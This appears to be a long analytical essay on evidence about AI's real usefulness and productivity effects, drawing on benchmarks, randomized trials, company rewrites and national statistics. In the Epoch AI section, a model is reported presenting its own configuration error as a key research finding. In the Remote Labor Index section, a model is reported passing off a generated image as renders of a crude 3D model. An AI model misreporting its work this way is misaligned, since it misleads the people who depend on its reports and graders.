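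OpenAI has reported a similar gap, with its models doing less well on tasks its employees give them than on the easier-to-verify tasks in METR's original set. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. A widening gap would be a serious problem for the premise, since usefulness would be falling further behind the scores. However, Naam estimated the METR horizons from a different index, which may exaggerate both the gap and its growth.

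### Context that test tasks leave out

METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to people and models new to the project, but real work is rarely like that. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and that goals may change along the way. Sometimes it is unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. Lee expects these differences to matter more as models take on work that lasts weeks or months. Testing models on such long tasks will also be expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

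In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin bases a harsher case on differences that METR itself listed in 2025 between its tasks and real work. A program can score every task, and no other person or agent works with or against the model. Few tasks limit the model's resources or penalize a single mistake, and the environment hardly changes unless the model changes it. METR also rated each task of a minute or longer for "messiness", or how much it resembled difficult real work. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Witkin thinks there is a strong case for treating this as the main result.

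Witkin also objects that METR found the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, and most were unlikely to win the bonuses it offered for speed, so they could earn more by working slowly. Witkin adds that models may have seen some solutions in training, because solutions to about a third of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of the test were already public. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

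This goes too far, because inflated human times would distort the rate of growth only if they were more inflated for long tasks. Witkin believes they were, since specialists might finish the long tasks much faster, but has no measurements. The result on messy tasks is harder to dismiss. It shows that messiness makes tasks harder for AI, but it comes from models released up to early 2025, when the best horizon was an hour or two, so it doesn't show how well today's models cope with messiness.

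A newer benchmark, ORGWorld, restores some of the missing context by simulating nine-hour workdays in which a model's responsibilities change and it has to follow the organization's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. The best model can evidently handle a changing workday, but it failed on about three days out of ten, and a worker with that record would need close supervision.

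### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Staff grade the results by hand, using a list of requirements they would apply to a human colleague. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task.

In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models, in which Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six met the full standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center.

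Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% is still a failed task. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back any of those results from an employee. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying, and someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but designed a graphic too cluttered to communicate much, whereas a human designer made a simple chart.

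Useful work can therefore lag far behind scores and then catch up quickly. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently of the others. If it meets each requirement 65% of the time, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time (0.65^10). At 82% the figure is 14%, at 95% it is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. A model that improves from 65% to 82% on each requirement would still fail most tasks, but another 17-point gain would let it complete most of them. Real requirements differ in difficulty, and a model probably misses the same hard ones repeatedly, so it may finish fewer tasks than this calculation suggests.

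Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. The finding that no model met the standard on any task is therefore less striking, because Epoch AI had already removed a task that a model could do.

The November results also show that models with similar benchmark scores can differ a lot in usefulness. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, yet they scored 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own work. Part of that gap could be chance, because there were so few tasks. But others had a similar impression of GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, a weekly review of AI news, Zvi (2026) calls it intelligent but a step back in many forms of usefulness. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank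 it first on their benchmark of 206 professional tasks but describe it as bad at software engineering.

### Benchmarks built from paid work

Epoch AI is a single employer with unusual work. The Remote Labor Index covers far more kinds of work, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements, audio production and data analysis. Its 240 projects, which clients paid freelancers to do, were worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese article on the index. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

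When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Some reports give 16.1%, an earlier figure from when Fable 5 had attempted only 218 of the projects. Marcus had guessed in May that Mythos, another Anthropic model, would score under 20% and perhaps under 10%.

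Part of the increase came from changes in how the agents were run rather than from better models. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, gave the newer agents a better setup, in which a second agent criticizes the work and the first revises it. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. It makes no difference to an employer whether a better result comes from the model or the setup, but the increase from 2.5% to 15.8% overstates how much the models themselves improved.

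The index gives the clearest evidence that a time horizon measured on software tasks does not carry over to work in general. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was close to the length of the median project. If the horizon applied here, the model should have completed roughly half of the projects, but its automation rate was 4.17%. The Center for AI Safety also found that a model's success rate does not fall as projects get longer, so a task's length is a poor guide to whether AI can do it, at least outside programming. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, yet they cannot transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

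Newer models still do better. Opus 4.8 had twice the automation rate of Opus 4.6, and Fable 5 nearly doubled it again. Agents have also improved since July at operating ordinary computer programs, which the Center for AI Safety names as a particular weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this ability, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Higher scores therefore do bring more useful work, but they give little idea of how much more.

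Automatic grading can overstate how much useful work AI models can do. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for older models matched that of human evaluators. But it accepted far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude, and the attractive picture came from an image generator. Noticing this requires opening and inspecting the 3D file, which the AI judge could not do reliably. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

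OpenAI's GDPval, which tests models on professional tasks, has a similar problem because it relies on experts in each field to grade the work. OpenAI also built an automated grader, but it agreed with the experts about 5 percentage points less often than they agreed with one another, and OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute. Kan and colleagues criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP. They think the best models will matter most in a few demanding fields, such as chip design and biology, because many ordinary tasks are not worth the price of using them. Their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate for that reason. Their selection is sensible for tracking the best models, but GDPval's broader one is more relevant to whether a whole country becomes richer.

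The cost of failed attempts matters for the Remote Labor Index too. If Fable 5 had spent the $150 limit on each of the 240 projects, it would have cost $36,000 to produce about 38 acceptable results, worth roughly $23,000 at the average project price of $600. Many projects probably cost less than the limit, and at the recent rate of price decline the same work would soon cost a fraction as much. A client would still have to pay someone to find the 38 good results among the 202 bad ones, or know in advance which projects to give to the AI.

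## What AI does for the workers and firms that use it

AI's productivity effect is the change it causes in output per hour worked, with quality held constant. The Remote Labor Index cannot measure this because it tests AI working alone, whereas in most jobs a person does some tasks with AI and the rest without it.

Saving time does not always raise productivity. Suppose AI lets a translator finish a document in six hours instead of eight. Output per hour rises by a third if the translator then goes home or starts another document, but it does not change if the translator spends the two saved hours waiting in the office for the next assignment.

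Workers may feel that AI has made them faster when it has only made the work less tiring. Even when productivity does rise, the employer may not make more profit. If every translation agency has the same AI, for example, competition may push prices down until customers get most of the benefit. The AI can also cost more than it saves. Uber used up its AI budget in four months, according to The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore*, and both Uber and Amazon found that using more AI did not mean producing more.

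### Why trials assign AI at random

Workers who choose to use AI may be more skilled than their colleagues, or have tasks that suit it better, so if they produce more, AI may not be the reason. In a randomized trial, researchers choose at random who gets AI. With enough people, the two groups will be otherwise similar, so AI is the likely cause of any large difference in their work.

Such a trial can measure the effect of offering AI or the effect of using it. Suppose output rises by 10% on average among workers who are offered a tool, but only half of them use it. If the offer makes no difference to the other half, the average effect on users is 20%. The 10% figure is more relevant to an employer deciding whether to buy the tool for everyone.

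When nobody has run a trial, economists look for a natural experiment, in which some workers got AI before others for reasons unrelated to their performance. A widely cited example comes from customer support.

### Early results from customer support and programming

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. According to the economist Imas's summary in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, agents with the assistant resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour. The gain was 30% to 35% for less experienced agents and minimal for the most skilled, whose work in some cases got slightly worse. Imas notes that the job suits AI unusually well, since it consists mostly of text and its results are easy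 to count.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on a more recent field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. AI made customer service faster and raised customers' ratings, but did not reduce how often customers had to try again. The extra speed was a real gain, but the higher ratings did not mean that the company was solving more problems.

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues ran the first well-known trial in programming, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). They paid programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible, and those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, finished 55.8% faster. But writing a simple web server is a standard exercise, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

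Zheyuan Cui and colleagues analyzed three randomized trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. They estimated that developers who used an AI coding assistant completed 26% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. Less experienced developers gained more. The effect also seems to have varied by employer. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) gives increases of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

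Pull requests are a weak measure of output because a developer can split the same work into smaller pieces. This may have happened in the trials, where commits, the individual saved changes that make up a pull request, rose by only 13.6%. That would mean about 10% fewer commits per pull request. The success rate of builds, which turn code into a working program, also fell by 5.5 percentage points. Developers with AI were probably more productive, but by less than 26%.

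### Developers who were slower but felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial, which was designed to avoid this problem. The trial recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects it covered. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the tasks were already fixed, how developers split up their work afterwards could not affect the result.

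The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, for $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. Some reported that working with AI took less effort, which may explain the error.

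Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, and they knew their projects so well that it had little to add. The projects were large and complex, averaging over a million lines of code, and the AI did not account for their unwritten conventions. Finally, the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to beginners or new projects.

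The size of the slowdown is also uncertain because the study had only 16 developers, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. But the developers' belief that AI had saved them 20% is well outside that range, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with better AI tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and published the results the following February (METR 2026).

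| Trial and group | Change in time when developers could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the raw numbers do not establish that AI saved time. METR thinks AI did save time, and more than the trial measured, because the trial left out much of the work that AI would have sped up most.

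Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Others joined but held back certain tasks, as 30% to 50% of developers reported in METR's surveys. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, for fear of being randomly assigned to do them without AI.

A few missing tasks like that can change the result substantially. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10%, plus one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. All nine take 36 hours without AI and 16.4 with it, a saving of 54%. If the developer withholds the long task from the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

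The distortion will probably get worse as AI improves, since developers will lose more when they are randomly assigned to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept that risk. Agents also made time harder to measure, because a developer who works on something else while an agent runs cannot easily say how long either task took.

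METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models make developers materially faster. This is probably true, but METR relies partly on conversations with the developers, and its first trial showed how wrong developers can be about their own speed. We can't learn much from either trial about the tools of December 2026, because the best models had a time horizon of about five hours when the second trial ended, compared with 27 hours now.

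METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that assign each developer, rather than each task, to an AI or no-AI group. The second design would stop developers from holding back tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

### Trials that measure the final result

The most convincing trial published in 2026 randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to have their mammograms screened either in the standard way, with two readings per woman, or with the help of AI. According to Imas, radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248 compared with 109,692). They also found more cancers (338 compared with 262) without wrongly flagging a larger share of healthy women. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which the screening may have missed, numbered 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other.

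This is close to an ideal demonstration that AI can raise productivity, because labor fell while quality rose. But it covers only one well-defined task, done by experienced radiologists in one country, and a 44% reduction in readings does not let a hospital treat proportionally more patients.

Firms often have to work out for themselves where AI is useful. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested how much this matters in a trial with 515 fast-growing startups. Every startup got access to leading models and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

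The startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the other startups and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted no more workers than the others did, and they wanted 39.5% less outside investment.

The revenue figure needs caution because the largest gains were among the top tenth of startups and the program lasted only ten weeks. One company the institute highlights went from no revenue to $40,000. If typical revenues were that small, a handful of successes could nearly double the average. Some new customers may also have come from competitors outside the trial, in which case the economy gained less than the startups did. The 12% increase in completed tasks is probably a better guide to the ordinary effect, though it too measures the benefit of knowing where to use AI, not of having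 access to it.

In trials at an online retailer, the effect of AI also depended on where the company used it. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2026) covers seven parts of the business. Imas reports that customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16%, while AI-written product descriptions raised them by about 2%.

### Who gains most

In the customer-support and coding studies, AI helped the least experienced workers most. A 2026 trial in Argentina by Guillermo Cruces and colleagues found a similar pattern for education. Its 1,174 participants worked on a business problem, some with an AI assistant. The assistant closed about 75% of the gap in scores between people with more and less education, but most of the gap returned when they later worked without AI.

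The pattern was reversed in a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, some of whom got a business adviser based on GPT-4. Revenue and profit did not change significantly on average, but businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those doing badly got 8% to 10% worse.

The difference may be that the Argentine participants all had the same problem to solve, whereas the Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. The startups faced a similar choice, and their gains were also largest at the top. Following AI can also backfire. In an earlier trial with 758 management consultants, those using GPT-4 worked 25% faster and produced better results on tasks within its ability. On a task beyond its ability, they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without it, apparently because they trusted confident but wrong answers.

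Short trials that measure only speed can also miss harm to learning. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming tool, some with AI and some without. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others.

### What companies report about themselves

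Studies of whole companies cover more of the economy than trials do, but they lack random assignment. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares US startups before and after the release of ChatGPT. Startups whose work was more exposed to AI became more productive and grew faster, but they also cut junior jobs. These startups may differ from others in many ways, so anything else that affected them differently at the time could distort the comparison.

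Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, also find productivity gains at companies that invest in AI. They trace these gains to knowledge that companies build by working with the technology and can still use afterwards. This explanation fits the startup trial, where companies with the same tools got different results. If it is right, gains would take time to appear, because companies have to build the knowledge first.

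Executives tend to report larger productivity gains from AI than their companies' revenues imply. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. According to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, the executives credited AI with raising labor productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025 and expected a 3.0% gain in 2026. But revenue implied 2025 gains of only about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services, and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

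Baslandze and colleagues think the extra output will probably come later. METR's study of developers suggests another possible explanation, that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Only the first explanation predicts that the gap between perceived and measured gains will close, so later surveys should help decide between them.

### Two large software rewrites

In 2026, two companies used AI agents to translate large programs into Rust, a programming language that prevents many kinds of memory error. One program was Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail. The other was the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says GitHub could not have afforded this rewrite before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's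 Codex, 2026) and *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) give further details.

| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of old code | more than 800,000 lines of new code |
| Duration | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of the AI | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| People | one engineer supervising | one engineer for most of it, about three weeks of that engineer's time, plus teammates |
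| The engineer's estimate without AI | three engineers for a year | a whole team for one to two years |

For Bun, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Some wrote code, while others saw only the finished changes and were told to find reasons why the code was wrong. If an engineer costs an employer $300,000 a year, three engineer-years would have cost $900,000, more than five times the AI bill.

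These projects show that agents can do some very large jobs under light supervision. They don't show how much AI helps on average, because companies seldom publish failed rewrites and nobody did the same work without AI for comparison. The estimates also come from people with an interest in the result. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and Toub works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

Rewrites also suit agents unusually well, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. Bun's test suite had over a million checks and, because it was written in a third language, worked equally well on the old and new code. Willison (2026) calls Sumner's account a description of extremely sophisticated engineering, so an ordinary team might not get the same result. Engineer's Codex expects agents to struggle more with new products, where nobody knows in advance exactly what the program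 should do.

The later costs are uncertain. Sumner reports that the rewrite introduced 19 known errors, all since fixed. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests with human review in GitHub's rewrite, but Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. If the code proves hard to maintain, part of the saving will disappear.

Time saved is a poor measure of these projects. Sumner says the team would never have spent a year rewriting Bun by hand and would have kept fixing its bugs one at a time. The AI made a more stable program possible, so its benefit is the value of that stability to users, not the three engineer-years a rewrite by hand would have taken.

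### How gains shrink on the way to output

A large gain on one task can become a small gain for a whole workforce. Suppose AI saves 25% of the time on tasks that fill 20% of the working week. It then frees 5% of a user's hours. If 40% of workers use AI this way, it frees 2% of all hours. If half of that time goes into producing more, output rises by 1%. As a formula,

gain in output = s × w × u × c

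where s is the time saved on each task, w is the share of the week those tasks fill, u is the share of workers who use AI, and c is the share of freed time that becomes output. (Multiplying is accurate enough for small savings but understates large ones.)

Better AI would raise s directly. But even if AI did the same tasks instantly, making s 100%, output would rise by only 4%, because the other 80% of the week would be unchanged. It matters more whether AI can take on new kinds of tasks, which would raise w. If AI saved 50% of the time spent on tasks that fill 40% of the week, the gain would also be 4%, and doing those tasks instantly would double it to 8%.

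The number of users, u, depends only partly on how good AI is. More reliable and cheaper AI would attract more users, but employers also have to allow it, pay for it and train people to use it. Better AI would do least to raise c, which depends on whether the company has more orders to fill and whether the rest of its work can keep up. In Imas's example, a programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review the code. If AI produces more code than the reviewers can handle, c could even fall.

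Companies can also raise these factors without better AI. The startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for the same models, which probably increased w.

The formula omits some effects that could make the total gain larger or smaller. It counts only time saved on work people already do, so it leaves out the extra cancers found in Sweden and the rewrite that Bun's team would never have done by hand. It also assumes AI saves time on every task people use it for. In METR's first trial, developers took 19% longer with AI (s = −19%), but they would have put s at +20%.

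## How far AI has spread and what national figures show

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households after its invention. The diffusion of AI determines how many workers use it and for how much of the week. Both affect how much a gain on one task raises output.

Workers can have access to AI through their employer, use it for as little as a single task, or use it intensively, for a large part of their job. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys that measured each of these in the United States in November 2025. About 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI, 41% used generative AI (which produces text, images or code) for work, and 12% used it for work every day.

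### Use by firms

The official figure for firms comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotation and asks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. In the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0% of firms with employees said they had, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to a table of the bureau's results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, about half of firms would be using AI by the end of 2029.

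Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the question changed. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the rate was 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025, when the bureau was still asking about AI used in producing goods or services. In November 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function, and the rate jumped to about 18%. The jump came from the broader question, so a chart that joins the two series would wrongly show a sudden boom in AI use.

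The wording changed again in October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports that an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2% in the first with the new wording, a difference that could be due to chance.

Firms have slightly underestimated their own adoption of AI. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers December 2025 to May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months.

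Large firms use AI most. In Willison's averages for the surveys up to early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. Use varies even more by industry. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives rates of 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail for May 2026, when the national rate was 19.8%.

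Because large firms employ most people, the rate is higher when counting workers instead of firms. Allen thinks this is probably the main reason the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives gave 78% in late 2025 while the Census Bureau's gave 18%. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weighted the bureau's answers by employment and got only 32%. Weighting therefore explains about 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys.

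Most of the gap must have other causes, and Allen suggests several. Executives may know more about their company's AI use than whoever fills in the Census form, or may feel pressure to report using it. Census respondents may assume the survey asks only about substantial use. Allen treats the 78% as an upper bound on access, which seems right, since a company with 5,000 employees can count as an adopter even if only one department uses AI.

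According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The figure comes from Ramp, a company that issues corporate payment cards, and its customers may not be typical of American firms.

### Use by workers

As of a March 2026 survey, about 55% of US workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 common tasks, such as writing or looking for technical help, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports results from a separate quarterly survey of working-age adults. The share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share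 of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%.

| What the survey measured | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workers whose firm has adopted AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Workers who have used AI for at least one of 11 tasks | March 2026 | 55% |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | Second quarter of 2026 | 39.2% |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | November 2026 | 25.0% |
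| Workers who used generative AI for work every day | November 2025 | 12% |
| Work hours in which people used generative AI | Second quarter of 2026 | 6.3% |
| Work hours that generative AI saved | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |

If people who used AI during the week work average hours, they use it for about 16% of their working time (6.3 ÷ 39.2), or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. They save about 5.6% of their working time, or a little over two hours. The Census survey's results are similar. Among people who had used AI at work in the past week, 25% said it saved them less than an hour and 31% said one to two hours.

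AI has spread to most kinds of work but has taken over little of any of them. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that in more than 80% of occupations, at least 20% of workers use AI, but that in less than 3% of job tasks do at least half of workers use it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

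Intensive use may have grown quickly since these surveys. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The poll covers personal use as well as use at work, so some of the increase may not affect output.

### The largest effect one could expect so far

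The time that workers say AI saves them gives a rough ceiling on its contribution to national productivity. The share of work hours they report saving rose from 1.6% to 2.2% in less than two years, or about a third of a percentage point a year. If workers had used all the saved time to produce more, AI would have added about that much to annual growth in output per hour. If they had used half of it, AI would have added less than 0.2 points.

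An effect of this size is practically invisible in national statistics. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses, which make up most of the economy outside farming and government, grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the BLS. It grew by 2.7% in 2024, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). The difference between those two figures is ordinary variation, yet it is larger than the whole contribution that workers' own estimates imply.

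The ceiling could be too high or too low. Workers may overestimate the time they save, as the developers in METR's first trial did. But time saved doesn't account for better quality or entirely new work. It is also a poor measure of what agents do when they work for hours without supervision, because a person may not think of that work as time saved on their own job.

### Productivity in the national statistics

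Productivity growth of 2.1% is above the average since the early 2000s, which Marketplace puts at 1% to 1.5%. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November, that AI has had a small effect on national productivity and that the recent pickup mostly predates the spread of generative AI. In September 2023, fewer than one firm in 25 was using AI to produce goods or services. Growth has also slowed since 2024, even as AI has spread.

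Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the change in the labor market is still to come. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it leaves out the models released since then and the rise in firms' use of AI from about 21% to 25%.

So far, AI has had a clearer effect on prices than on productivity. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centers has raised the price of memory chips and other equipment. Software has also become more expensive, perhaps because it now includes AI features. Together these increases raised headline inflation.

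If AI were already raising productivity, the effect should appear first in the industries that can use it most. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sorts American industries into three groups by exposure to AI. Productivity has grown fastest in the most exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services). But the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, and the most exposed industries were already ahead, so their lead is weak evidence for an effect of AI.

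*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) looks for AI's effect using a statistical model of the official industry data. In the main version of the model, AI is associated with higher productivity and lower use of inputs, but the result is less robust in an alternative version.

### The information sector

The best evidence of AI's effect in the national accounts comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) compares output per worker in that sector with output per worker in the whole economy.

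| | Information sector | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly average, 2010 to 2026 | 7.68% | 1.22% |
| Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 13.70% | 2.17% |
| Difference | 6.0 points | 0.95 points |

More than half of the sector's recent growth is its usual pace, but the extra six points are still large. Although the sector has only 1.8% of employment, its workers each produce about four times as much as the average American worker, so it accounts for about 7% of output. The six extra points therefore add about 0.4 points to national growth, a little under half of the national improvement in the table.

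Workers who use AI should not get credit for all of this, because the information sector also sells AI. Carollo and colleagues note that companies that produce AI models already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. Such a company can have very high revenue and few employees, which raises the sector's output per worker even if its own staff work no faster. Those sales are real output, but they measure how much customers spend on AI rather than how much they gain from it.

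Finance and professional services would be a better test, because they mostly buy AI. A single year is also a short period for judging an industry whose measured output depends on how statisticians adjust for changing software prices.

### Jobs for young workers

National employment figures show little effect of AI, but it may have reduced employment for some groups of workers. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to follow employment by age and occupation after the release of ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

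The 13% comes from a comparison within firms. If higher interest rates shrink a software company, employment tends to fall in all its occupations, and the method removes that common decline. It cannot remove a shock that affects junior programmers more than their colleagues. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and a company with too many programmers may stop recruiting graduates first.

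A fall of this size would hardly affect the national unemployment rate. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 7% of all jobs and a fifth of those jobs are in the most exposed occupations, losing 13% of these exposed jobs removes about 0.2% of all jobs. The losses could still damage young people's later careers because, as Soto and colleagues point out, junior workers learn by doing entry-level tasks.

If AI caused the decline, it should be larger at firms that use AI, but the American payroll records do not show which firms those are. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about AI chatbots to administrative records on workers and employers, and found that the fall in young people's employment was only weakly related to firms' use of AI. Their earlier paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), covered 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. It found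 no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

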